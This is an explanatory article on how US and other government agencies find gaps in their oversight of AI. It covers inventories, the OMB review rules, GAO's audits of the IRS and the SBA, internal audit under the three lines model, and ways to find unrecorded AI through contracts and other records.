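# How government agencies find blind spots in their oversight of AI: recurring reviews and internal audits

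## What is a blind spot in AI oversight, and who looks for one?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit applications, pick tax returns for audit, answer callers' questions and flag suspicious activity on their own networks. Each application of AI to one agency task counts as an AI use case. US federal law requires agencies to list their use cases in an AI inventory. The lists have grown quickly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reported 10 use cases in August 2022 and had 126 by June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

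A blind spot is a risk or failure in an agency's use of AI that its existing oversight would not reveal. That oversight includes approvals, tests, risk ratings and alerts. Auditors call these controls, meaning measures intended to prevent or detect a failure. A modest error is a blind spot if no alarm, reviewer or complaints desk would ever pick it up, but a serious fault that sets off an alarm the next morning is not.

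Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that scores each new claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud. Claims above 80 go to an investigator, and the agency withholds payment until the investigator has finished. The agency tests the tool and approves it. Every month, the team that runs it checks one figure, the share of flagged claims in which investigators confirm fraud, and for two years that share stays well above half. During that time, the tool starts giving high scores to people who have recently moved house, and the honest claimants among them wait three months for their money. The team can't see this from the monthly figure, which doesn't measure who is wrongly flagged or how long they wait.

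The same invented agency could have at least seven kinds of blind spot:

1. A system nobody recorded. A regional office has acquired a second scoring tool as part of a larger software contract, and headquarters does not know that it exists.
2. A system rated too low in risk. The agency classed the tool as office support because an investigator takes the final decision, although the score alone is enough to stop a payment.
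3. A control that exists only on paper. Investigators must write down why they agree with a score, and they paste the same sentence into every file.
4. Monitoring that measures the wrong thing. The team tracks confirmed fraud and ignores the delay to honest claimants.
5. A change made after approval. A manager lowers the threshold from 80 to 60, and nobody repeats the original test.
6. A duty nobody has the staff to perform. The rules call for a yearly check for bias, and the only analyst who could run it has left.
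7. A rule that does not cover a new kind of AI. The agency wrote its rules for scoring models. Its staff now also use a chatbot to summarise claim files, and no rule requires anyone to test the summaries.

A low rating matters because the rating determines which safeguards apply. US federal rules reserve their strictest requirements for high-impact AI, which the 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services.

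### Blind spots at a real agency

The IRS audit shows how one of these gaps can lead to another, because an unclear reporting rule left AI systems out of the agency's inventory. GAO found that the inventory omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometric means. IRS officials had not known that the contractor was using AI. The inventory also omitted several tools that gather online information for criminal cases. IRS policy required staff to report all AI, but it did not specify that this included contracted tools or tools for law enforcement. The officials responsible told GAO that they knew of the governance process but had not realised that it applied to them.

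In another case, the IRS had recorded a legitimate use of a model that helped select tax returns for audit for research purposes. Two other business units later began using the model to select returns that looked noncompliant, but all three uses stayed under one inventory entry. The IRS defended the single entry by saying that the uses share a similar goal. GAO replied that the programmes involve different groups of taxpayers, and that separate entries would let the agency weigh the risks of each and decide whether each is high-impact. GAO has the stronger argument, because under a single entry nobody is prompted to check whether a rating that suited the first use still suits the third.

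Staff losses made matters worse. The IRS team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors, in the first months of 2025. It suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries, and by May it was accepting entries that gave little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, which is reasonable to a point, since a partial entry at least discloses that a system exists. But written instructions still required staff to state the expected benefit of every use case, and more than a quarter of the entries in June 2025 omitted it. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries.

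Cuts elsewhere may also weaken monitoring. IRS officials warned that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency would carry out fewer audits and so collect less data on audit outcomes for training its models. Anyone checking whether a model picks the right returns would need the same data.

GAO asked about records, staffing and management, so its findings do not show that any of these tools treated a taxpayer wrongly. Other agencies kept poor records too. GAO's earlier survey of the large civilian agencies, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories.

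### Monitoring, periodic review and audit

Agencies have three ways to look for problems in an AI system that is already in use, and people often use the terms for them imprecisely.

Monitoring is routine, frequent measurement by the people who run the system, so it can reveal sudden changes quickly. If the supplier of the hypothetical fraud tool delivers a faulty update on a Tuesday and the number of flagged claims triples, monitoring can show the increase on Wednesday. But a team can monitor only the systems it knows about, and only the quantities it has chosen to measure. Measuring confirmed fraud more often would never have revealed the delayed claimants.

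A periodic review is a scheduled re-examination of a system, its risks and its controls. The reviewer rechecks the assumptions behind the approval, including whether the tool still does the task the agency approved it for, on the same sort of people, whether the risk rating is still right, and whether the monthly figure captures what matters. At the IRS, the teams responsible for use cases must validate or update their inventory entries and supporting documents at least once a year and whenever a change makes the records inaccurate. A periodic review should catch the lowered threshold in the invented agency, which would appear in the monitoring data only as a busier month. But the reviewer usually starts from the file and what the system's owner says, so the review can miss investigators pasting in the same sentence each time, because the file looks complete.

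In an internal audit (covered in its own section below), staff of the same organisation who neither run nor approve the system examine the underlying evidence themselves. They might draw a sample of claims and read the investigators' reasons, or search purchasing records for tools that nobody listed. They can also test the monitoring and the periodic reviews, since the people who carry those out are badly placed to check their own work.

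In-depth audits are slow and cover few systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, published in January 2021, analysed in detail three of the many dozens of algorithms that Dutch ministries and the bodies that carry out their policies had supplied. It examined governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls such as access and back-up, and ethics. Few agencies could examine every system that thoroughly every year. GAO worked on its IRS audit from April 2024 to March 2026. By the time it published, the inventory it had tested was nine months old and the IRS had issued a new AI policy. Audits are therefore poorly suited to catching a recent faulty update, and the Dutch auditors told the government that continuous monitoring was necessary.

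### The three lines model

The usual scheme for dividing these jobs comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. In its 2020 position paper on the three lines model, revised in 2024, the IIA distinguishes roles by their relation to management.

The first line consists of the people who deliver the service and manage its risks day to day. In the invented agency, these are the fraud unit and the team that runs the scoring tool. The second line provides expertise and support on risk, and monitors and challenges how the first line manages it. For AI, it typically includes the people who write the agency's AI rules, keep the inventory and check that the fraud unit has followed the procedure. The third line is internal audit. It gives assurance, which is an independent opinion on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective.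 It may also give advice, but it doesn't make management decisions. Internal audit answers to a governing body, such as a board, which sits above all three lines. The lines work at the same time, not in sequence.

According to the IIA, second-line roles "are never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, though people outside the profession often assume they are independent because they check the first line. The IRS's AI governance policy illustrates why they are not. It makes one senior official responsible for promoting the adoption of AI across the agency and also for overseeing compliance, maintaining the inventory and setting up independent reviews of high-impact uses. That official has a stake in the success of the programme under review, although there is nothing improper in such a post.

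The second line can also shrink. In March 2025 the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI use cases in response to changing federal guidance, which left oversight to the business units using the AI. A new policy in February 2026 brought back a panel of experts for high-impact uses.

Government agencies fit the model less neatly than companies do. *Applying the Three Lines Model In the Public Sector*, a 2022 joint paper by the IIA and INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, acknowledges that many public bodies have no board. In that case the head of internal audit should report to the highest authority with direct oversight of the organisation, who may well be the person in charge of management. Small agencies may also have no separate risk specialists, so first-line staff take on second-line work. Internal auditors sometimes help, but the paper warns that if they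 begin to plan, decide or enforce, they are in effect working as a second line and can no longer give an independent opinion on those activities.

In July 2026 the IIA replaced its position paper with a new statement that keeps the three lines, and announced it on its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, describes an unchanged core with more on accountability, independence and coordination. The risk-software company Protecht, in *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), agrees that little of substance has changed. But it adds that internal auditors wrote the new guidance from their own point of view, and that a less charitable reader could see them expanding into work that risk specialists commonly do.

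The lines need to coordinate because a risk can go unchecked even when each line does its own job. The fraud unit may assume that the AI governance team tests for bias, while the governance team assumes that internal audit will. One remedy is an assurance map, a chart that lists who checks each risk and shows unchecked risks as empty spaces. The IIA's professional standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with other providers of assurance, partly to expose such gaps. But the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 60% of organisations had not started to integrate this work or were at an early stage, and only 9% of respondents reported a mature effort. The survey comes from Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, and was not specific to government, so it gives only a rough idea of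 where agencies stand.

### Auditors outside the three lines

National audit offices are clearly outside the model. GAO in the United States and the Court of Audit in the Netherlands are not part of the agencies they examine, and they report to the legislature and the public. The IIA treats external auditors like these as a source of additional assurance.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to individual US agencies, are harder to place in the three lines. The IIA and INTOSAI list the US Office of Inspector General under internal assurance, but note in the same table that inspectors general report to Congress. The law suggests that they belong outside the three lines. Under the statute reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General*, an inspector general answers only to the top two officers within the agency, and neither may stop an audit. Only the President can remove an inspector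 general covered by this provision, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons in writing at least 30 days beforehand. By contrast, in an agency without a board, the job of an ordinary internal audit head may depend on the person whose management the audit unit examines.

These outside auditors supply much of the public evidence about blind spots in government AI, because most internal audit reports stay inside government. Under US law, in the text on GovInfo, an inspector general must post a final audit report online within three days of submitting it to the head of the agency. Under the US government auditing standards, as set out in GAO's *Report Distribution*, auditors should likewise make their reports public unless the law or the terms of the work limit distribution. Internal auditors follow separate rules and communicate their results to people in a position to act on them.

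In Britain, even sharing internal audit reports within government has been contentious. A 2020 review by Lord Maude, quoted in the Government Internal Audit Agency's *Protocol for Sharing Internal Audit Reports* (2022), called for an end to the custom of keeping these reports confidential to the audited body. He wanted senior ministers and officials at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office to see them, which falls well short of publication. The agency still made sharing conditional on the agreement of the department's own accounting officer. Elsewhere, members of the public may have to request the reports. The Australian Treasury, for instance, published the documents on its *Internal audit reports* page because someone filed a freedom of information request.

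The Netherlands is an exception. In 2016 its government adopted a policy of publishing final internal audit reports, and in 2022 it wrote the policy into law, according to PEMPAL's *Transparency and Internal Audit Reports* (2026), a presentation for a network of public finance officials. Ministries have deadlines for publishing the reports, and parliament receives an overview every six months. Ministries may redact or withhold a report for reasons such as state security or personal privacy, and the auditors' working files remain confidential.

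This difference in publication skews the public record. When an internal auditor finds a gap and the agency quietly closes it, the case usually leaves no public trace, so the published cases tend to be gaps that remained after an agency's own checks until an outsider found them.

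## What recurring reviews do government rules require?

US federal agencies must list their AI use cases at least once a year and must schedule reassessments of their high-impact AI. The main government-wide rules do not specify how often those reassessments take place. These rules are in M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

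The memorandum covers AI that agencies develop, buy or use, except as part of a national security system. Most of its review duties apply only to high-impact AI, and intelligence agencies are exempt from those. For other AI use cases, the yearly inventory is the only recurring check the memorandum requires.

### The duties in M-25-21

**Inventory.** Each agency must inventory its AI use cases at least annually, send the list to OMB and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Someone has to look at every use case to prepare the list, but only to describe it. The benefits agency in the earlier example could report its fraud tool accurately every year and never learn that the tool delays payments to honest claimants.

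**Impact assessment.** Before it deploys high-impact AI, an agency must complete an impact assessment, a written record of the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects. The assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and a procedure for reassessment after significant modifications. It must also include comments from an independent reviewer, who works for the agency but took no part in developing the system. The reviewer looks for concerns or gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must receive the comments before signing. The memorandum doesn't bar people who operate the system from reviewing it, so a member of the fraud unit could in principle review the unit's own tool.

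**Testing and human review.** After deployment, agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review "where feasible" to identify harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights. OMB does not define feasibility or require an agency to record why a review was not feasible. A separate sentence, which contains no exception, requires agencies to design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context. An agency therefore can't use "where feasible" to justify having no monitoring, but it has some room to argue that it didn't need to have a person review the system.

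A waiver is formal permission to use a system without one or more required safeguards. An agency's Chief AI Officer may grant one after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

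**Discontinuation.** Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. OMB sets no maximum length for pilots, so one could stay outside the ordinary reviews for a long time. However, agencies must track the certifications centrally, which gives reviewers a list of pilots to check.

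None of these duties sets a review interval, meaning the time between two scheduled reviews of the same system. The yearly deadlines apply to the inventory and to waivers. An agency must therefore review a high-impact system's waiver every year, but it reviews a system without a waiver on whatever schedule it wrote into the impact assessment. The benefits agency could write "every five years" without violating any clause in M-25-21.

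This flexibility lets agencies match reviews to the expected risk, as OMB wants. High-impact AI ranges from tools that help read breast scans to tools that remove personal details from documents, and a single interval would suit some of these badly. But OMB could have set a maximum interval and let agencies choose anything shorter, as it had done a year earlier.

### Changes that call for a new review

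The memorandum also sets event triggers, which are changes or incidents that require a review before the next scheduled one. The main trigger is a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that "meaningfully alters the AI's impact, rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading" to users, overseers or the people affected. Changes in functionality, underlying structure or performance can qualify. A significant change in the context, scope or purpose of the use can also qualify, even if the software stays the same.

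When the manager in the invented agency lowered the fraud threshold from 80 to 60, the agency also began holding up claims that scored between 60 and 80. The original test measured mistakes only among claims that scored above 80, so its error rate no longer describes the people whose payments stop. The change should count as a significant modification, although the manager may think of it as adjusting a setting.

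The definition is hard to apply because it depends on a change's effect. Staff must judge whether the change has made an earlier evaluation misleading, and sometimes they can find out only by evaluating the system again. A supplier's update might look trivial in the release notes but still alter the scores of thousands of claimants. An agency can make this easier by listing in advance the kinds of change that always require a review.

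The text is also slightly inconsistent. The clause on impact assessments requires procedures for significant modifications "to an underlying AI system", but the definition also covers changes in how people use the system. When the two IRS units took over a research model to select tax returns, they changed its use but not necessarily the model itself. An agency whose procedures cover only software updates would miss a case like that.

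### The yearly minimum that OMB dropped

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued in 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The older memorandum did require human review of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, its two categories, at least once a year and after significant modifications.

It was also more specific about the content of a review. Reviewers had to determine whether the context, risks, benefits and agency needs had changed, and whether the existing safeguards still dealt with the risks. They also had to run new tests of the system's performance in real-world conditions. An internal authority with no direct part in developing or operating the system had to oversee the review, so the fraud unit could not have overseen a review of its own tool.

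M-24-10 also required the full AI governance board of each large agency, including the deputy secretary or equivalent, to meet at least twice a year. M-25-21 keeps the boards but sets no minimum number of meetings.

No one knows how well the yearly reviews would have worked, because OMB rescinded the memorandum before the first yearly cycle ended. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the practices in place, and OMB rescinded it about four months later, on 3 April 2025. Agencies therefore have little experience with the requirement to draw on when choosing their own review intervals.

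### What agencies reported in April 2026

The 3 April 2026 deadline applied to a fairly small part of government AI. The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 use cases, 12% of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) reported 445 high-impact use cases, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

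Reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The answers, collected in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely:

- The Department of Labor reported that it had implemented every practice and had paused or discontinued any use case that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use case.
- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact use cases. It retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment, where the requirements did not apply.
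- NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use case had proper safeguards. Its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use case that did not yet meet all the requirements. It changed the rating of another system, for managing records, to not high-impact.
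- The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact use cases.
- The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not respond to the reporters.

Labor reported stopping systems and Veterans Affairs took some out of use, so the duty to discontinue had some effect. But the Environmental Protection Agency's system shows that a missed requirement does not automatically lead to a shutdown. Under M-25-21, the agency should have stopped using the system unless it had a waiver for whatever was missing. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not need that waiver, because it had rated the tool as not high-impact.

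Some agencies met the deadline by lowering a system's rating. An agency should correct a rating that it set too high, but lowering a rating also ends the review duties without making the system any safer. Reviewers therefore have good reason to check ratings that changed shortly before a deadline.

A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, which partly explained its silence. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told the reporters that the shutdown did not excuse it, since agencies had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had effectively had two years, because M-24-10 contained many of the same practices.

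Even complete answers would have revealed little about whether agencies repeat their reviews. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report, for each deployed high-impact use case, whether they have tested the AI, completed an impact assessment and obtained an independent review, and whether they have a process for ongoing monitoring. The form has no field for the date of the last review or the next one, so an agency that reviewed a system once in 2026 and never again could give the same answers every year. Adding those two dates to its own internal inventory would take an agency little work, and would let anyone sort the list to find overdue reviews.

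### Guidance since the memorandum

Later guidance has mostly affected which systems the duties cover. In December 2025 OMB issued a memorandum on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to make sure that the models agencies buy are reliable and free of ideological bias. That memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), treats the requirements of M-25-21 as still in force and advises agencies to check even free, open-source models against those requirements before use.

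An August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI probably falls outside the high-impact category when it supports the evaluation of applicants or quality control before a job offer, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The two positions are compatible if a human evaluator actually decides on other grounds. But an agency that follows the hiring memo without checking how evaluators use the output could wrongly drop a system from its review schedule.

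### How the IRS made the duties routine

The IRS manual of February 2026 assigns the duties in M-25-21 to particular people. The central figure is the "accountable agency official", usually a manager who answers for the results of a use case and has the authority to accept its risks. For high-impact AI, the process in the IRS manual runs roughly as follows:

1. The accountable official decides whether the use case is high-impact and records the decision in the inventory. The IRS has added a category of its own to OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, namely AI that influences whether a taxpayer faces an audit or which parts of a return the audit covers.
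2. The project team tests the system, puts the other minimum practices in place and completes the impact assessment, including a reassessment schedule.
3. The AI Assurance Team, a group of specialists in fields such as privacy, law and IT security, reviews whether the team has met the requirements. It records the outcome in the inventory.
4. The accountable official accepts the risk. The inventory must show the official's name and the date of approval, and operational use can then begin.
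5. Each year the project team validates its records, which cover the use case itself and the models and datasets behind it. The central AI team can also order a check at any time.
6. If the use case has a waiver, the accountable official must justify it again each year. The Chief AI Officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, must certify it, and cannot delegate the power to approve waivers to anyone at the IRS.

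The manual also makes the idea of a significant change more concrete. Teams must update the model and data records after changes such as retraining a model, adding new data, changing the output, or changing the purpose or scope of the use. Staff can recognise most of these changes without first measuring their effect. For purchased AI, teams must seek contract terms that require the supplier to tell them before it adds new AI features. Without such a term, an agency may not know that an event trigger has occurred.

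If high-impact AI performs badly, the accountable official must plan to stop using it until it complies. If the IRS cannot reduce the risk enough, its manual requires the agency to suspend access, halt operations, secure the data and begin remediation.

The process is weakest after approval. In the yearly validation, the team that owns the records checks them itself. The AI Assurance Team, which is more independent of the project, must review the system before an official accepts the risk, but the manual sets no date for another review. The impact assessment must include a reassessment schedule, but the IRS doesn't specify the interval. If the invented fraud tool went through this process, its team could confirm every year that the name, purpose and data sources were still correct, and nobody outside the team would have to look at delayed claims.

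A rule on record-keeping could also make later reviews harder. The IRS keeps a use case's documentation for the life of the system plus three years, but keeps test logs only until newer ones replace them. A reviewer checking whether errors have grown slowly over several years may find detailed results for only the latest test and summaries of the earlier ones. Keeping the old logs would let reviewers compare detailed results across those years.

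### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Other governments combine scheduled reviews and event triggers in different ways. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, from its Digital Transformation Agency, requires assessments of use cases that meet set criteria. The EU AI Act is a law that covers both companies and public bodies. It places duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, and adds further duties for public bodies that use AI in areas the Act classes as high-risk, such as access to public benefits.

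| Rules | Main review duties for public bodies | Dates of application |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Complete an algorithmic impact assessment before use. Review and update it on a schedule, and when the system's functionality or scope changes. Monitor outcomes. | In force since April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the requirements added in June 2025. |
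| Australia: Policy for the responsible use of AI in government | Assess the impact of use cases within the policy's scope. Revisit the assessment when a use case changes materially. | Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025, with some duties phased in later. |
| EU AI Act: public deployers of high-risk AI | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use, and update the assessment when its contents are out of date. Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Suspend use if it presents a serious risk. | Originally 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the date to 2 December 2027 for most public-sector uses. Systems already in service with public authorities have until August 2030. |

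Canada's directive, like M-25-21, requires a review schedule but sets no general interval. The EU Act relies more on events. A public body must update its fundamental rights assessment when it considers that something in the assessment has changed, such as the groups of people affected or how long it uses the system. This works if the body notices the change. The invented agency did not know that its tool had begun to give high scores to people who had moved house, so it would have seen no reason to update its assessment. A scheduled review can catch some changes that nobody noticed, provided the reviewer looks at new evidence.

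### Who sets the interval?

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind. Its section on governance recommends that an organisation plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management process and the results, define who is responsible, and decide how often to hold the reviews. NIST does not recommend a specific interval.

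This advice covers the process of managing risk as well as its results. An agency that followed it would ask whether its fraud tool still works and whether its method of rating and checking tools would have revealed a problem. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to draw on the NIST framework for additional practices. The corresponding passage of M-25-21 doesn't mention the framework, but agencies can still use it.

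An agency that wants a maximum interval therefore has to choose one (discussed below) and write it into its own policy. It could also restore the two parts of M-24-10 that made the yearly review more than a paperwork check: new tests under real conditions and oversight by someone who neither built nor runs the system. M-25-21 explicitly encourages agencies to develop their own practices beyond its minimum.

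## How does an agency find AI that is missing from its records?

An agency can schedule reviews only for the AI it knows it has. To find the rest, it has to search records kept for other purposes, such as contracts, privacy assessments and network logs, and question suppliers and staff directly. GAO's audit of the IRS shows in detail what an inventory can miss and why.

### What the IRS inventory missed

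Many of the 126 active use cases in the June 2025 inventory were added late. GAO counted 43 that began before August 2022, when the IRS first reported its AI publicly, but entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Another 27 entered several months after they began, and 11 took one to two years or longer. IRS policy tells teams to submit a use case as soon as managers approve resources for it. Yet a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems did not appear in the inventory until June 2025, although work on it began in November 2022. Any review that started from the inventory during those two and a half years would have missed the tool.

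Some of the delay was hard to avoid. The IRS created its internal inventory only after it had compiled the 2022 list, and federal instructions on what to count kept changing. Agencies had to list every regression model (a common statistical tool for predicting one quantity from others), however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. The growth from 10 entries to 126 therefore includes both new systems and old ones that staff were recording for the first time, though 84 of the 126 began after May 2022.

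GAO also counted 62 flawed entries among the systems that were listed, though this does not mean 62 out of 126, because one of its checks included inactive use cases. Nearly 10% of entries lacked a status or a stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether the AI was in use. At least 10% left out a business unit that helped to build or use it. One entry combined two tools for programmers, a translator between programming languages and a chatbot that answers questions about code. The tools' owners confirmed that they operate independently, but the IRS argued that both belong to the same scenario. A combined entry can hide a system almost as well as a missing entry does, because a reviewer may test the translator, mark the entry as checked and never test the chatbot.

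Some deployment dates in the inventory were wrong, which was a more immediate problem because the IRS was using them in the autumn of 2024 to schedule reviews before an OMB deadline. The agency corrected the dates after GAO pointed out the errors.

The IRS has since started adding two entries for ID.me, which was missing from its records altogether. Its Criminal Investigation unit's online research tools were also missing, and the unit planned to submit seven more use cases. GAO found these gaps by reading documents, some from its other IRS audits, and by interviewing the officials responsible. It did not search the whole agency, so more systems may be missing.

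Outsiders see even less of an agency's AI use. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 use cases as sensitive or as exempt research, which left 61 that it could publish. The Treasury's public inventory of January 2026 listed only 25 of those individually, because use case owners or the Treasury had withheld some. A supplement by GAO (2026) gives details of 57. Anyone checking an agency's records for gaps needs the internal list, because the agency may already know about a system that is missing from the public one.

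### Why nobody had listed them

Like the IRS policy, the agency-wide requests for new entries and the internal presentations on AI rules had a gap on contracted and law enforcement AI. Criminal Investigation officials gave two further reasons. They had found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear on commercial tools, and they worried that an entry would reveal sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief, general entry in the main inventory, with the details in a separate one. That seems right, because the people who schedule reviews need to know that a tool exists and who is responsible for it, but not which websites it reads.

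The larger gap was in purchasing. About 80% of the listed use cases involved contracts, but as of May 2025 the procurement office had not searched existing contracts for AI. An official there told GAO that thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. The office also had no process for spotting AI in new contracts. It was waiting for the Treasury to explain how to apply new OMB purchasing rules, and the IRS was still waiting in December 2025.

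The AI governance team's quality-check list had no step for confirming that an entry described a single use case, and the instructions for owners did not explain when a project needed more than one entry.

GAO recommended that the IRS identify all its existing contracts involving AI and tell the people responsible for them which rules apply, and the IRS agreed. Its February 2026 policy specifies when the rules cover third-party AI and how to treat sensitive use cases, but staff who never read the policy will learn this only if the agency repeats it in its requests and presentations.

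### An agency that published no list for years

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which provides small firms with capital, advice and help winning government contracts, published its first AI inventory in March 2026. The requirement to publish one dates from a 2020 executive order and a 2022 law. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, describes what went wrong.

The SBA adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, but believed it had no AI to report publicly for 2021 through 2023. Officials told GAO that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency introduced a central form for reporting AI from any unit, and its internal list for that year had 21 use cases. The SBA promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024, but did not. Officials could not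 explain why, or establish whether the agency had sent its list to OMB. Nobody had documented the main decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

By March 2025 the SBA had paused or retired every use case it had deployed from that list. The inventory it published a year later contained seven newer projects, all at an early stage. The agency missed a late-January deadline for that inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. GAO recommended that the SBA write procedures and assign responsibility for the inventory. The SBA agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the agency to carry out the recommendation and to submit a plan within 45 days of enactment.

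The SBA's history is a reason to distrust a report of no AI. In GAO's 2023 review of 23 large civilian agencies, 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned use cases, only about 200 of them in use, and three reported none. GAO's analysis of the reported use cases could expose blank fields and wrong entries, but it was unlikely to expose a system that nobody had reported. Two agencies had made the opposite mistake and listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO still found gaps.

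### Asking every unit and searching contracts

The easiest way to search is to ask every unit, including regional offices and investigators. At the IRS and the SBA, the problem was how officials asked and whom they asked. A manager who buys an identity-checking service may honestly answer no to "Do you use AI?" but could probably answer "Does any tool or supplier score, match, summarise or recognise things for you?" Units with nothing to report should also have to reply, so that the agency does not count silence as a no.

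A search of contracts can then find systems whose owners did not recognise them as AI. It could go as follows:

1. Procurement staff and the AI governance team draw up the search terms together. IRS buyers had used terms from OMB guidance without asking the governance team for others. Useful additions would include "risk score", "face matching", "transcription" and the names of known products.
2. They search the full text of the contracts, including technical attachments, since a title such as "case management services" gives nothing away. The IRS began using contract software in 2025 that has an AI feature for exactly this kind of search, and it had even listed the software in its AI inventory. As of May 2025, procurement officials had no plans to use it to look for AI.
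3. They test the terms on contracts already known to involve AI. The IRS could have used the contracts behind the 101 use cases that it had labelled as commercial products or as developed with contractors. If the search misses a third of the known cases, it will probably miss at least as large a share of the unknown ones, and the terms need work.
4. Someone reads the results and asks each contract's owner what the product does, which removes the false alarms.
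5. The owner registers each confirmed use case and receives the rules that apply to it.

IRS procurement officials warned GAO that keyword searches can miss AI because contracts describe the result an agency wants and often leave out the technology. A contract for identity checks might specify how quickly the supplier must confirm a person's identity without mentioning biometrics. An official who had tried out keyword searches nevertheless considered them feasible, partly because the agency's technical capabilities had improved. A search can find some systems with little effort, but a lack of results does not prove that an agency has no more AI.

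Contract searches also miss anything staff obtain without a contract. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* notes that many powerful AI tools are free or cheap, which makes it easier to skip the checks that central IT departments normally run.

### Comparing the inventory with other records

Other offices may already know about a system that the AI team has never heard of. At the IRS, teams developing AI must also go through privacy and IT security processes, so the privacy and IT security offices have their own records. An agency can compare its AI inventory with records like these and with card payments, invoices and lists of installed software.

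In the invented benefits agency, a keyword search might miss the regional office's fraud-scoring tool if the contract mentions only case management. But the tool processes claimants' personal data, so the privacy office may have an assessment that describes an automated score. When the AI team compares the privacy assessments with the inventory, it finds no entry matching this one, and someone calls the regional office.

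Records of the same system can be hard to match because one office may file it under the supplier's name and another under the project's name. Matching is much easier if each inventory entry includes the contract number and the reference number of the privacy file. The team should also look for inventory entries with no privacy or security file, since those systems may have skipped a required check.

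Software licences can also point to unrecorded AI. SBA's *AI inventory* (2026) has a consolidated version with estimated licence counts for categories of AI use. If a unit holds 400 licences for an AI assistant but has registered no use case, the AI team has good reason to ask what people do with it. Old proposals are another source. The IRS has an internal website, the Enterprise AI Front Door, where the governance team assesses ideas for new AI. A team could check which of last year's ideas went ahead without an inventory entry.

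None of these records is complete. A tool that uses no personal data may have no privacy file, and an office that skipped the AI rules may have skipped the privacy rules too.

### Asking suppliers about new features

Software that contained no AI when the agency bought it may contain some now. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, interviewed staff at ministries, municipalities and other public bodies about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers heard more and more often that existing IT suppliers were suddenly offering AI functions. These functions may arrive in an update without a new purchase, so neither a contract search nor an invoice check would reveal them.

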